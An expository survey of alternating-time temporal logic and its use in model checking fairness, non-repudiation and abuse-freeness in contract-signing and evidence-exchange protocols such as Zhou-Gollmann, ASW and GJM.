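# Game logics for verifying protocols: ATL, coalitions and security based on incentives

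## Protocols as games, and how ATL describes them

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for stating what a group of participants in a system can bring about, whatever everyone else does. A typical statement is "Alice and the bank together can make sure that the payment eventually arrives". A computer program can decide whether such a statement is true in a finite model of the system, a task called model checking. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman presented a first version of ATL at a conference in 1997, and their paper *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002) gave it the form that later work has mostly kept.

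The three computer scientists had open systems in mind, meaning components whose behaviour depends partly on surroundings they do not control. Protocols fit this description because they are rules about who sends which message and when, and participants can choose to break them. In *Game Theory and Logic for Non-repudiation Protocols and Attack Analysis*, Melissen (2013) distinguishes security from other requirements on a computer system, such as a lift arriving, whose failure benefits nobody. When a security property fails, somebody usually benefits and may have worked to make it fail.

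### An exchange between parties who distrust each other

Suppose Alice and Bob have agreed on the wording of a contract and want to swap digital signatures over a network. In the simplest protocol, Alice sends her signature and Bob replies with his. Nothing forces either of them to continue, so Bob can stop once he has Alice's signature, leaving him with a signed contract and her with nothing. Jamroga, Melissen and Schnoor (2014), in *On Defendability of Security Properties*, call this naive contract signing. If Bob went first, Alice would have the same advantage.

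The situation is a game because each party's outcome depends on the choices of both. Alice and Bob have a reason to cooperate, because each needs the other to get a signature. They may also have a reason to compete, because each might like to receive a signature without giving one. Melissen considers such protocols worth studying with game theory and logic because of this tension.

Contract signing is one case of fair exchange, in which parties swap two items and no party gets what it wants while an honest party is left without its due. An honest party is one that follows the protocol's instructions, whatever its preferences are. Fairness protects only honest parties. A protocol in which nobody ever sends anything is fair, so designers also ask for effectiveness, which means that the exchange can go through.

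In non-repudiation, the parties exchange evidence. Kremer, Markowitch and Zhou (2002) explain in *An Intensive Survey of Fair Non-repudiation Protocols* that when Alice sends Bob information, neither should be able to deny having taken part. Bob needs evidence of origin (NRO) to show that Alice sent the message. Alice needs evidence of receipt (NRR) to show that Bob got it. In one of Melissen's examples, a student who receives marks by e-mail wants proof that they came from the teacher, because anybody can forge a sender's address. In another, a customer who cancels a phone contract by e-mail wants proof that the company received the cancellation. In both cases the evidence has to convince an outside judge, such as the university administration or a court.

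The order of messages is again a problem, because Bob will acknowledge only what he has received, and once he has received it, Alice cannot be sure that he will acknowledge it. The survey *Multi-Party Non Repudiation Protocols* treats this as the basic difficulty of sending a message directly to someone you do not trust.

### Game structures, runs and strategies

To ask precise questions about such a protocol, one first models it as a concurrent game structure, which is a graph of states with a finite set of players. Each state is labelled with the propositions (basic facts) that are true there. In each state *q*, every player has at least one move, and all players choose at once. Their moves (*j*₁, …, *j*ₖ) together determine the next state, δ(*q*, *j*₁, …, *j*ₖ). The structure is turn-based if only one player has a real choice in each state.

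The 1997 version of the logic used a slightly different model, in which each player chooses a set of possible next states, and the one state common to all the chosen sets comes next. *Game-Based Verification of Contract Signing Protocols*, a set of course slides from the University of Texas at Austin, still uses this model. Descriptions that name the moves directly are easier to read.

Naive contract signing is turn-based and needs five states.

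| State | Situation | Who chooses | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | Nobody has sent anything | Alice | s1 if she sends, s3 if she stops |
| s1 | Bob holds Alice's signature | Bob | s2 if he replies, s4 if he stops |
| s2 | Both hold a signature | nobody | s2 |
| s3 | Alice stopped, and neither holds anything | nobody | s3 |
| s4 | Bob stopped, and only he holds a signature | nobody | s4 |

Each of the three end states leads back to itself because a run in ATL is an infinite sequence of states, each following from the previous one by some combination of moves. The proposition *a* means "Alice holds Bob's signature" and is true only in s2. The proposition *b* means "Bob holds Alice's signature" and is true in s1, s2 and s4.

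A strategy specifies a player's move at every point in the game. In general, it is a function from finite histories to moves, so each move can depend on everything that has happened so far. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state.

Given a coalition *C*, a strategy for each of its members and a starting state, the outcomes are all the runs that remain possible when the members of *C* follow their strategies and everyone else does anything. If Alice's strategy is to send, the two outcomes from s0 are the runs s0, s1, s2, s2, … and s0, s1, s4, s4, …. If her strategy is to stop, the only outcome is s0, s3, s3, …. A joint strategy for Alice and Bob always leaves exactly one run.

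These definitions assume perfect information, meaning that every player sees the whole state. Real participants often see only part of it. A player who cannot tell two situations apart needs a uniform strategy, which picks the same move in both.

### What the formulas mean

ATL's distinctive symbol is ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, read "the members of C have a joint strategy to ensure that". A temporal operator always comes directly after it. Here φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

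- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ ("next"): with some joint strategy of C, φ holds one step later in every outcome.
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G φ ("always"): with some joint strategy of C, φ holds in every state of every outcome, including the first.
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F φ ("eventually"): with some joint strategy of C, every outcome reaches a state where φ holds.
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ φ U ψ ("until"): with some joint strategy of C, every outcome reaches a state where ψ holds, and φ holds in all the states before it.

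"Eventually" is really a special case of "until", since F φ means the same as *true* U φ. Formulas can also contain "not", "and" and "or", and they can sit inside one another. Take this one, at state s0 of the signing example:

⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩X (⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩F *a* ∧ ⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩G ¬*a*)

The formula is true, and it expresses the flaw in the protocol. By sending her signature, Alice can bring about a state in which Bob can decide whether she ever gets his.

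In the definition, the coalition commits to a strategy first, and that one strategy has to work against every response. So when players move simultaneously, a coalition may be unable to force a goal even though the remaining players cannot prevent it. Alur and colleagues give a one-step game in which two players each pick 1 or 2, and a proposition *p* becomes true if the picks match. Player 1 cannot ensure *p*, because player 2 might pick the other number, and player 2 cannot prevent *p*, because player 1 might pick the same number. In turn-based structures, however, whenever a coalition cannot force a goal, the remaining players can prevent it.

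### How ATL differs from its neighbours

Computation tree logic (CTL), the standard branching-time logic, has two quantifiers over runs: "on every run" and "on some run". ATL can express both. The empty coalition controls nothing, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ means "on every run". The coalition of all players can steer the system along any single run, so its quantifier means "on some run". Luna, Sierra and Zanarini (2014), in *Formalizing Alternating-time Temporal Logic in the Coq Proof Assistant*, note that ATL restricted to these two coalitions is equivalent to CTL.

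Unlike CTL, ATL can express what some of the participants can guarantee without the others' cooperation. Alur and colleagues take an example from hardware, a protocol that keeps the memories of several processors consistent. Its designers wanted no processor to be permanently locked out of memory. An earlier verification expressed this in CTL by requiring that there always be a continuation in which processor *a* reads and one in which it writes. This guarantees access only if all the processors cooperate. The ATL version puts ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ in front of each "eventually" and guarantees access for *a* whatever the other processors do. Protocols among people who distrust one another usually need this second kind of guarantee.

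ATL* extends ATL by allowing any combination of temporal operators in the goal after ⟨⟨C⟩⟩. For example, it can express that player *a* has a strategy under which either requests eventually stop or grants keep coming forever. ATL cannot express this because each temporal operator must have its own ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ directly in front of it.

The restriction also affects how goals combine. Suppose player *a* stands in a hall between two rooms, left and right, and each door locks behind whoever passes through it. The ATL formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F *left* ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F *right* is true, since the player has a strategy for reaching each room, but the ATL* formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(F *left* ∧ F *right*) is false, since no single strategy reaches both.

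If the doors are unlocked, so that the player returns to the hall after each visit, the ATL* formula becomes true, but only for a player with memory. A memoryless player makes the same choice in the hall every time and never visits the other room. Alur and colleagues point out that memoryless strategies are enough for every ATL goal, but not for every ATL* goal.

### Computing the answer

The model-checking algorithm for ATL is based on one operation, Pre(*C*, *T*), where *C* is a coalition and *T* is a set of states. Pre(*C*, *T*) is the set of states in which the members of *C* have a combination of moves that ensures the next state is in *T*, whatever the other players choose.

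The algorithm for finding the states where ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F φ holds starts with the states where φ is already true. It then adds every state from which *C* can force the next state into the current set, and repeats this step until a round adds nothing. This must happen eventually because the number of states is finite, and the final set contains exactly the states where the formula is true. For ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φ U ψ), the algorithm starts with the states where ψ is true and adds a state only if φ also holds there.

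Alice and Bob's joint goal is the completed exchange, *a* ∧ *b*. The starting set is {s2}. The first round adds s1, because Bob can reply, and the second adds s0, because Alice can send. The third adds nothing, because s3 and s4 lead only to themselves. The result is {s0, s1, s2}, which contains the initial state, so ⟨⟨Alice, Bob⟩⟩F(*a* ∧ *b*) is true. The protocol is therefore effective, meaning that the two can complete it together.

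For Alice alone, the starting set is again {s2}. The only other state with an edge into this set is s1, where Bob chooses the next move. He can go to s4, so Alice cannot force the next state into the set. The first round adds no states, so the algorithm halts with {s2}, and ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F(*a* ∧ *b*) is false at s0.

The rounds also yield the strategy. Each state added in a round has a move that leads into the states already collected, so a player who always makes that move gets closer to the goal at each step. The move depends only on the current state, so memoryless strategies suffice.

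The computation for "always" works in the opposite direction. It starts with all states where the condition holds and repeatedly removes those from which the coalition cannot force the next state to stay in the set, until there are none left to remove. Let *cheated* be true only in s4, where Bob has quit after getting Alice's signature. To check whether Alice can prevent this, the computation starts with {s0, s1, s2, s3}. The first round removes s1, because Bob can move from there to s4. The second round removes nothing, since Alice can go from s0 to s3. So ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩G ¬*cheated* is true at s0, and Alice can guarantee it by stopping immediately.

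Stopping protects Alice by giving up the exchange. An honest Alice also cannot stop, because the protocol requires her to send. If we remove that option and run the algorithm again, s1 drops out in the first round and s0 in the second, because the only remaining edge from s0 leads to s1. An honest Alice has no protection, so the protocol is not fair.

Both procedures compute fixed points, which are sets that another round leaves unchanged. "Until" is the smallest solution of the equation *X* = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X *X*), where the italic *X* is the unknown set and the upright X is the "next" operator. "Always" is the largest solution of *X* = φ ∧ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X *X*. Luna and colleagues used these equations to define the operators in Coq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Their method requires a person to construct the proof, but it also covers systems with an unlimited number of players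 and states, where searching a finite graph is impossible.

### Calling in a third party

The usual way to fix an unfair exchange is to add a trusted third party, which the others assume will follow the protocol. In a version that Melissen discusses, Alice sends her signature to the third party, which asks Bob for his and forwards both only after it has collected both. In the University of Texas at Austin slides, the third party is a player with exactly one strategy, because its next action is fixed in every state, so it cannot favour either side.

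If the third party hands over both signatures in one step, the game structure no longer contains the dangerous state in which Bob holds Alice's signature and she holds nothing, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬*cheated* is true for an honest Alice as well. If the signatures travel separately, the network must also deliver each of them eventually. The answer to ⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F(*a* ∧ *b*) does not change, because Bob can still refuse to sign, and no protocol can prevent that without forging his signature.

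A third party that handles every exchange easily becomes a bottleneck. Optimistic protocols avoid this by using an off-line third party, which takes part only when something goes wrong. *A multi-party optimistic non-repudiation protocol* (Markowitch and Kremer, 2001) applies this approach to non-repudiation. For contracts, the best-known design is ASW, which Asokan, Shoup and Waidner published in 1998. As Jamroga and colleagues describe it, Alice and Bob first exchange commitments, which are binding declarations that they intend to sign, and then exchange signatures. If an expected message fails to arrive, the party waiting for it can turn to the third party, which either marks the session as aborted or issues a replacement contract with the same legal force, depending on the stage.

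The savings come with added complexity, because an optimistic protocol contains sub-protocols for aborting and resolving, and a participant can often choose when to invoke them. Melissen argues that the many additional paths make fairness harder to check by hand and a formal method necessary.

### What checking costs

Model checking ATL under perfect information seems to take little computation. Alur and colleagues show that the algorithm can run in time proportional to *m* · ℓ, where *m* is the number of transitions in the game structure and ℓ is the length of the formula. The problem is PTIME-complete, meaning it can be solved in polynomial time and is as hard as any problem that can. The signing example has only seven transitions, so one can check it by hand.

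Time linear in *m* can still be long, because the number of players and the number of states can each make *m* enormous. Transitions count combinations of moves, so ten players with two moves each produce 1,024 transitions from a single state. The exact complexity therefore depends on the family of models used, as *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (2008) works out in detail. The number of states is usually the bigger problem. It typically grows exponentially with the size of the system's description, and thirty yes-or-no variables already allow more than a billion states. Melissen notes that the state space of security protocols is likewise exponential in the number of rounds.

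Model checkers reduce the problem by encoding sets of states compactly instead of listing each state. This suits the algorithm because Pre takes a set and returns a set. Alur and colleagues report such an implementation in the tool MOCHA, which is also used for contract signing in the Texas slides.

Model checking is much harder for ATL* than for ATL. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that the running time can grow as an exponential of an exponential. The standard procedure translates the temporal goal into an automaton that reads a run and accepts it if the goal is met, then combines the automaton with the game structure and solves the resulting game. The running time grows so quickly because the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the goal. For formulas of bounded length the problem is PTIME-complete, and goals for protocols tend to be short, so the worst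 case somewhat overstates the difficulty. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL*AS*, built the first dedicated tool for full ATL* over infinite runs, nearly three decades after the logic was introduced. Before that, users had to use a checker for a more expressive logic.

### Worst cases and rational players

A formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ is true only if the coalition C has a strategy that succeeds against every behaviour of the other players, including behaviour that harms those players themselves. Suppose the contract is worthless to Bob unless Alice also has his signature, say because a court will enforce it only if both can produce a copy. Bob would then lose the deal and gain nothing by stopping at s1. The algorithm still returns that Alice cannot ensure the exchange, because a concurrent game structure contains no information about the players' preferences.

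Security analysis often calls for this caution. Jamroga (2004), in *Using Multiple Models of Reality*, observes that models of this kind assume the worst possible response from the rest of the world and therefore give a lower bound on what an agent can achieve. If ATL model checking shows that Alice is safe, then as far as the model is accurate, she is safe whether Bob is malicious, careless or acting from motives nobody has guessed.

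Jamroga and colleagues argue that the same caution can be too strong a standard for protocols, because the only way to break a protocol may be one that no sensible participant would choose. It can also be too weak, because a coalition may have a strategy that reaches the goal but good reason never to play it. For example, ⟨⟨Alice, Bob⟩⟩F(*a* ∧ *b*) is true because the two can complete the exchange. But if Bob would rather keep Alice's signature and give nothing back, and Alice expects this, she will not send it.

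Judging a protocol by what its participants would choose requires adding their preferences to the game. A utility function assigns each player a number for every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the player likes better. A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player, and so determines the whole run. A solution concept is a rule that selects which of a game's profiles count as rational. The most familiar is Nash equilibrium, which selects the profiles where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

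Melissen illustrates the idea with two competing businesses that simultaneously send each other either useful or useless information. Receiving useful information is worth 5,000 euros, and giving it away costs 1,000. If both send something useful, each gains 4,000, but either could gain 5,000 by switching alone to something useless, so this profile is not an equilibrium. If both send something useless, each gets nothing, and whoever switches alone loses 1,000. This is the only Nash equilibrium, although both businesses would be better off if both sent something useful. For contract signing, the result depends on the payoffs one assigns, in particular on how much Bob values holding the other party's signature without having given his own.

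ATL is used to check whether a coalition has a strategy that achieves its goal whatever the other players do. An equilibrium analysis of the same graph identifies the strategy profiles in which no player would gain by switching strategy while the others keep theirs, and checks whether the protocol reaches its goal in those profiles. ATL cannot express this comparison between strategies directly because it has no names for them, but Strategy Logic can because it has strategy variables.

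## A non-repudiation protocol with a trusted third party

Zhou and Gollmann (1997) designed the protocol in *Efficient non-repudiation protocol* to reduce the third party's workload in an exchange of evidence. The protocol is optimistic, meaning that the participants call on the third party only if one of them cannot get the evidence it expects. It is short enough to follow message by message, and it was one of the first security protocols checked with ATL.

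### Four messages and a deadline

Alice has a message *M* for Bob. She wants evidence of receipt (NRR), and he wants *M* with evidence of origin (NRO). The protocol splits the message into a ciphertext and a key, so that Bob can acknowledge the ciphertext before he can read *M*. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (Brice, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) describes an undisturbed run as follows.

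1. EOO: Alice encrypts *M* with a fresh key *k* and sends Bob the ciphertext with her signature on it.
2. EOR: Bob returns a signed receipt for the ciphertext.
3. EOOₖ: Alice sends the key, again with her signature.
4. EORₖ: Bob returns a signed receipt for the key.

Complete evidence, for either party, covers both the ciphertext and the key.

| Last message to arrive | What Bob holds | What Alice holds |
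|---|---|---|
| EOO | ciphertext and evidence of its origin | nothing |
| EOR | the same | receipt for the ciphertext |
| EOOₖ | *M* and complete NRO | receipt for the ciphertext |
| EORₖ | *M* and complete NRO | complete NRR |

Until Alice releases the key, either party can stop without losing anything. If Bob's first receipt never arrives, she stops, and he is left with a ciphertext he cannot read. Alice is at risk once the key reaches Bob, because he then has everything he wanted and she has a receipt for the ciphertext only. In naive contract signing, she could do nothing at the corresponding point. Here she can send the key to the third party with a signed request, Subₖ. The third party publishes the key with a signed confirmation, Conₖ, which Alice can use in place of Bob's missing receipt.

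Bob can use Conₖ too, as evidence of where the key came from. He needs this protection because Alice might collect EOR, skip the third message and go straight to the third party, which would complete her evidence while he still had no key. So there are two ways to complete each kind of evidence:

NRO = EOO received ∧ (EOOₖ received ∨ Conₖ received by Bob)

NRR = EOR received ∧ (EORₖ received ∨ Conₖ received by Alice)

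Bob also has to know when to check for the key. If Alice could submit it at any time, he might ask the third party today, find nothing, and miss a submission she makes tomorrow. Alice therefore states a deadline *t* in her first message, and the third party accepts no submission after *t*. Bob can ask once after the deadline, and if the key is not there, the exchange has failed for both.

The deadline protects Bob, but Alice must start the recovery in time. If EORₖ is missing, she cannot tell whether Bob is cheating or the network is delaying her key or his reply. She does not need to know, because the recovery completes the evidence on both sides in each case.

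### Channels as a player

Kremer and Raskin (2003) proposed treating non-repudiation protocols as games, in work they first presented in 2001. They modelled the protocols in the 1997 format for ATL, wrote the requirements as formulas and checked them with Mocha. Others had already analysed exchange protocols with Murφ, a tool that searches the reachable states of a finite model. Chadha, Kremer and Scedrov explain in *Formal analysis of multi-party contract signing* (2005) that Mocha's advantage over Murφ is that it lets users state properties of strategies.

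This kind of model treats the communication channels as a player that can deliver a message or hold it back. A delay can happen by chance, or Bob can cause it if he has some influence over the network. Placing the channels in a coalition with Bob covers both possibilities, because the coalition can time every delivery to suit him.

Brice and colleagues model the Zhou-Gollmann protocol as a small game. Each of the four messages between Alice and Bob produces two events, its sending and its delivery. Subₖ and the two deliveries of Conₖ bring the total to eleven. A state records which events have happened and which of the four players moves next, so there are at most 2¹¹ × 4 = 8,192 states. Many of these are unreachable because a message cannot be delivered before it is sent.

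Eleven events are enough only because the model assumes perfect cryptography. Messages are symbols, nobody can forge a signature, and Bob cannot read *M* without *k*. A player can send only what it can build from what it has received, so Bob cannot produce EOR before EOO arrives. Brice and colleagues also leave out the data that tie each message to a particular run of the protocol, so their model cannot reveal attacks that reuse messages from an earlier run. Chatterjee and Raman (2010) report in *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing* that Shmatikov and Mitchell added an intruder to their Murφ models and found weaknesses of this kind in two contract-signing protocols.

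The modeller must also decide how reliable the channels are. Chatterjee and Raman distinguish three types, and the University of Texas at Austin slides explain how to represent each in Mocha.

- An operational channel delivers every message within a known time. In the model, it transmits immediately.
- A resilient channel delivers every message eventually, with no known limit on the delay. It has an extra "idle" move and a constraint that rules out idling forever.
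- An unreliable channel may never deliver. It has the "idle" move without the constraint.

The constraint is necessary because a finite graph that allows a delay of any length also contains a run in which the message never arrives. If that run counted, Alice could never be sure of reaching the third party, and every protocol that relies on a third party would fail. In a variant called fair ATL, only the runs that satisfy the constraint count. "Fair" here refers to how the channels behave, not to fair exchange.

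Protocol designers usually assume unreliable channels between the participants and resilient channels to the third party. Melissen notes that a third party with resilient channels to both participants can replace a resilient channel between them by relaying messages. The third party relays the key this way in the recovery procedure.

### The fairness formula

Kremer and Raskin's requirement that the protocol be fair to Alice is

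¬⟨⟨Bob, channels⟩⟩F (NRO ∧ ¬⟨⟨honest Alice⟩⟩F NRR)

It is easiest to read from the inside out.

- ⟨⟨honest Alice⟩⟩F NRR is true if Alice can make sure of getting her receipt with moves the protocol allows, whatever Bob and the channels do.
- NRO ∧ ¬⟨⟨honest Alice⟩⟩F NRR is true in an unfair state, where Bob has his evidence and Alice has no way to guarantee hers. A state where she merely lacks NRR for the moment is not unfair.
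- ⟨⟨Bob, channels⟩⟩F in front of the bracket means that Bob and the channels can force the game into an unfair state.
- The first ¬ denies that they can.

ATL re-evaluates the inner ⟨⟨honest Alice⟩⟩ in each state. The strategy that Bob and the channels used to reach that state no longer binds them, so Alice needs a strategy that works against anything they might do next.

Suppose that requests in the Zhou-Gollmann protocol reach the third party immediately. Alice releases the key only after EOR has arrived and while there is still time for a recovery. When Bob's evidence becomes complete, she already holds half of hers and can get the other half by sending Subₖ, because the third party's only strategy is to answer. The state could become unfair if she let the deadline pass, but Bob and the channels cannot force her to do that, so the formula is true. Fairness to Bob is the same formula with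 the roles exchanged, and it holds because he can collect Conₖ after the deadline.

The formula is weaker than it looks. Naive contract signing is effective, and it satisfies the corresponding formula if Alice can stop at the start, but if she stops, she gives up the exchange. Melissen points out that checking fairness and effectiveness separately can hide this conflict, because one strategy doesn't have to provide both.

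### Five definitions of fairness

Melissen compares five definitions from this literature. Kremer and Raskin proposed strong fairness and non-enforced fairness (the formula above). Chadha and colleagues added strategic, weak and invariant fairness. All five protect Alice only while she is honest. She may still have choices, because a protocol can permit a step without requiring it, and the definitions differ in how well they assume she will choose.

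| Fairness | Formula | Assumption about Alice's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G (NRO → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F NRR) | None: every permitted choice must lead to NRR |
| Strategic | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G (NRO → ⟨⟨honest Alice⟩⟩F NRR) | She may choose badly until Bob has NRO, and chooses well from then on |
| Non-enforced | ¬⟨⟨Bob, channels⟩⟩F (NRO ∧ ¬⟨⟨honest Alice⟩⟩F NRR) | She chooses well throughout |
| Weak | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G (NRO → ⟨⟨everyone⟩⟩F NRR) | She may choose badly until Bob has NRO, and then everyone cooperates, Bob included |
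| Invariant | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G (Stop → (NRO → NRR)) | None, but only states after she has stopped count |

Small changes to the Zhou-Gollmann rules show how the first three differ. If the rules require Alice to start a recovery whenever EORₖ is late, strong fairness holds, because she gets her receipt whichever honest course of action she takes.

If the rules permit the recovery but don't require it, strong fairness fails, because Bob might stay silent and Alice might never act. Strategic fairness also fails, because Alice can let the deadline pass and reach a state where Bob has NRO and she can no longer secure NRR. Non-enforced fairness still holds because she could have acted in time.

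Without the deadline, and with recovery still optional, strategic fairness becomes true because Alice can turn to the third party in any state where Bob has NRO. Strong fairness remains false because she might put off doing so forever.

Melissen objects that strategic fairness mixes two incompatible assumptions. If Alice is rational enough to choose well, the definition is too strong because it also considers states she would never enter. With the deadline and an optional recovery, it rejects a protocol in which a sensible Alice is safe. If she cannot be relied on to choose well, the definition is too weak because having a good strategy does not mean she will follow it. Without the deadline, it accepts a protocol in which a careless Alice may never get her receipt.

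The mixture does make sense for a participant who makes mistakes but eventually notices them. For that participant, strategic fairness means that any mistake made so far can still be repaired. Kremer and Raskin's two definitions fit the usual cases more directly. Strong fairness suits software that may take any permitted step, and non-enforced fairness suits a participant who plans ahead.

Chadha and colleagues introduced weak fairness to simplify verification. It gives Alice little protection, because a protocol can satisfy it even if her receipt depends entirely on Bob's goodwill. It is still useful as a test, because a protocol that fails it also fails strategic and strong fairness.

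Invariant fairness makes errors easier to exhibit, because a violation is a single run leading to a state where Alice has stopped and only Bob has evidence. Showing that Alice has no strategy requires considering all her possible moves and the replies to them. The definition assumes that Alice can no longer obtain NRR once she has stopped. It also places no condition on a run in which she waits forever, because *Stop* never becomes true.

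A separate requirement, timeliness, deals with endless waiting. The Texas slides give a formula for contract signing, which in terms of evidence becomes

⟨⟨honest Alice⟩⟩F (Stop ∧ (¬NRR → ¬⟨⟨Bob, channels⟩⟩F NRO))

Alice must be able to reach a point where she can stop. If she has no receipt by then, Bob must be unable to obtain his evidence, even with the channels' help. In the Zhou-Gollmann protocol, she can always reach such a point by the deadline. If EOR has not arrived, she has not released the key, and if she has released it, she can complete her evidence through the third party.

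### Verdicts and the channels behind them

Kremer and Raskin used Mocha to analyse several optimistic protocols. Brice and colleagues report that the pair verified the Zhou-Gollmann protocol against a list of ATL conditions, which together are equivalent to an equilibrium condition. In the version Brice and colleagues describe, messages to and from the third party arrive immediately.

The protocol depends on this fast link from Alice to the third party. If the channel were only resilient, Alice could send Subₖ an hour before the deadline *t* and have it arrive an hour late. The third party would reject it, so Bob would keep his complete evidence and Alice would never get hers. Sending it earlier would not guarantee that it arrives in time, because a resilient channel has no maximum delay. An operational channel has a maximum delay that Alice knows, so she can send the request early enough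 to arrive before *t*.

The fairness formula detects this problem only if an honest Alice has to release the key once EOR arrives. Bob and the channels can then force an unfair state, which makes the formula false. If she may withhold the key, the formula stays true, but only because she can refuse to complete the exchange.

In *Analysis and improvement of ZG off-line TTP non-repudiation protocol*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2009) also trace a weakness of the protocol to its deadline. They propose a revision that prevents an attacker from exploiting a delayed request to the third party.

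Chatterjee and Raman studied related protocols using a different method called synthesis, in which an algorithm searches for behaviours that achieve the participants' objectives. They assumed unreliable channels between the two parties and resilient channels to the third party. In their analysis, an attack is a deviation by some participants that achieves all their own objectives and defeats the objective of someone who follows the rules.

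Chatterjee and Raman found that the Kremer-Markowitch protocol, another optimistic design, is free of such attacks. A certified-mail protocol by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner did not qualify because of known vulnerabilities. A contract-signing protocol by Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie was fair to both signers but violated their objective for the third party. In Chatterjee and Raman's model, the third party has no deadline. It aborts or completes the exchange depending on which request reaches it first, so it still answers a delayed request.

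Mocha evaluates formulas as if every player could see the whole state. Melissen shows that Kremer and Raskin's formula gives counterintuitive results for players who cannot see all of it.

### Messages of any size

A finite model contains only the messages that the modeller included, so the modeller has to anticipate what dishonest participants will do, as Kähler, Küsters and Truderung (2007) point out in *Infinite State AMC-Model Checking for Cryptographic Protocols*. If Bob could cheat by wrapping two old messages inside a third, and the model has no move for this, Mocha cannot find the attack. Brice and colleagues defend finite models for fair exchange by arguing that honest participants can discard any message with the wrong structure. This argument works for attacks based on the order of messages, but not for attacks that use a constructed message that passes for a genuine one.

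Kähler and colleagues let the dishonest player send any message it can construct. They model this player as a Dolev-Yao intruder, a standard attacker that controls the network and can take messages apart, combine them and encrypt them with any key it knows, but cannot break the encryption itself. Because this intruder can always build a larger message, the game has infinitely many states, and the method of adding states until nothing changes may never finish. Honest participants still follow finite trees of instructions, in which each branch specifies what to send after receiving a message of a certain form, and they may also wait.

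For this model, the three researchers asked whether an algorithm can decide if a protocol satisfies a formula of the alternating µ-calculus, a logic that has explicit fixed-point operators and can express everything in ATL*. They found an algorithm for a large part of this logic under two conditions.

The first condition is that honest participants are "greedy", meaning they never ignore a message that fits their instructions. Kähler and colleagues consider this reasonable because typical protocols already work this way.

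The second condition is that there must be no scheduled secure channel from the intruder to an honest participant. Secure channels are those the intruder does not control. A direct secure channel links two participants, while a scheduled one stores messages in a buffer, which is a player that controls when they are delivered. This condition does not weaken the intruder, who can still use direct channels.

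If either condition is dropped, the problem becomes undecidable even for a single, fairly simple formula, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

The algorithm also limits where the intruder may appear in a formula. Every coalition that includes the intruder must stand behind an even number of negations and every other coalition behind an odd number, or the other way round. In Kremer and Raskin's fairness formula, dishonest Bob is the intruder. His coalition with the channels stands behind one negation and honest Alice behind two, so the formula meets this condition. Kähler and colleagues report that every property Kremer and Raskin formulated meets it.

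For formulas of this form, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, or co-NEXPTIME-complete if the pattern of negations is reversed. A problem is in NEXPTIME if a machine that always guesses correctly could solve it in exponential time. Kähler and colleagues prove their bound in terms of the length of the protocol's description, whereas the polynomial bound for ATL on a finite graph is in terms of the size of the game graph, which is much larger.

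## Contracts with several signers and dishonest coalitions

A fair protocol can still let one signer decide whether a contract goes through. Suppose Alice is buying Bob's house, and at some point in the protocol Bob can either complete the contract or cancel it, whatever Alice does. If he can prove this to another buyer, Charlie, he can ask Charlie for a higher price and sell to Alice if Charlie refuses. A protocol is abuse-free if no signer can ever prove to an outsider that they alone can decide whether the contract goes through.

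### Two strategies in the same state

Kähler (2008), in *Strategy Properties for Cryptographic Protocols*, calls a state unbalanced for Alice if Bob has one strategy there to obtain a valid contract and another to prevent her from obtaining one. With *a* for "Alice holds Bob's signature" and *b* for "Bob holds Alice's signature", the condition in ATL is

⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩F *b* ∧ ⟨⟨Bob⟩⟩G ¬*a*

In such a state, Bob has an advantage over Alice. A protocol is balanced for Alice if no such state is reachable.

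An advantage can be worth money even if Bob cannot prove that he has it. *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*, by Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues, gives the example of a broker who offers to sell shares at a fixed price and a buyer who commits to the purchase. While the buyer waits for the next message, the broker looks for someone who will sell her the shares for less. If she finds one, she completes the contract. Otherwise she aborts it by telling the trusted third party that the buyer never replied.

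In an abuse-free protocol, a signer may have an advantage but cannot prove it to an outsider. Under the definition by Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues, Bob only has to prove to Charlie that Alice is taking part in the protocol, which is easier than proving that he has both strategies. A protocol that is abuse-free in this sense therefore gives Alice more protection.

*Game Analysis of Abuse-Free Contract Signing* (Kremer and Raskin, 2002) uses ATL to study abuse-freeness in two protocols, ASW and the design by Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie (GJM). It finds the existing definition ambiguous and proposes a stronger one, which requires that once the other side can prove that Alice has started the protocol, that side can no longer make the exchange fail.

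ATL has no operator for what convinces Charlie, so Kremer and Raskin marked the convincing states by hand with a proposition called prove2C. Kähler, Küsters and Wilke (2006), in *A Dolev-Yao-based Definition of Abuse-free Protocols*, later gave a definition that doesn't need this labelling. They also showed that ASW and GJM are both unbalanced. The signer at a disadvantage is either the one who starts the protocol or the one who responds, depending on how the third party behaves.

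### Promises of rising strength

In 1999, Garay and MacKenzie published a contract-signing protocol for any number of signers. The signers P1, …, Pn and a trusted third party T agree in advance on the text and on the order of the signers. Before anybody signs, they exchange promises to sign.

Each promise is a private contract signature, which its maker creates for one particular recipient. Only the maker and T can convert it into an ordinary signature. Because the recipient can fake such a promise, and only the maker, the recipient and T can tell the fake from a real one, showing a promise to Charlie proves nothing.

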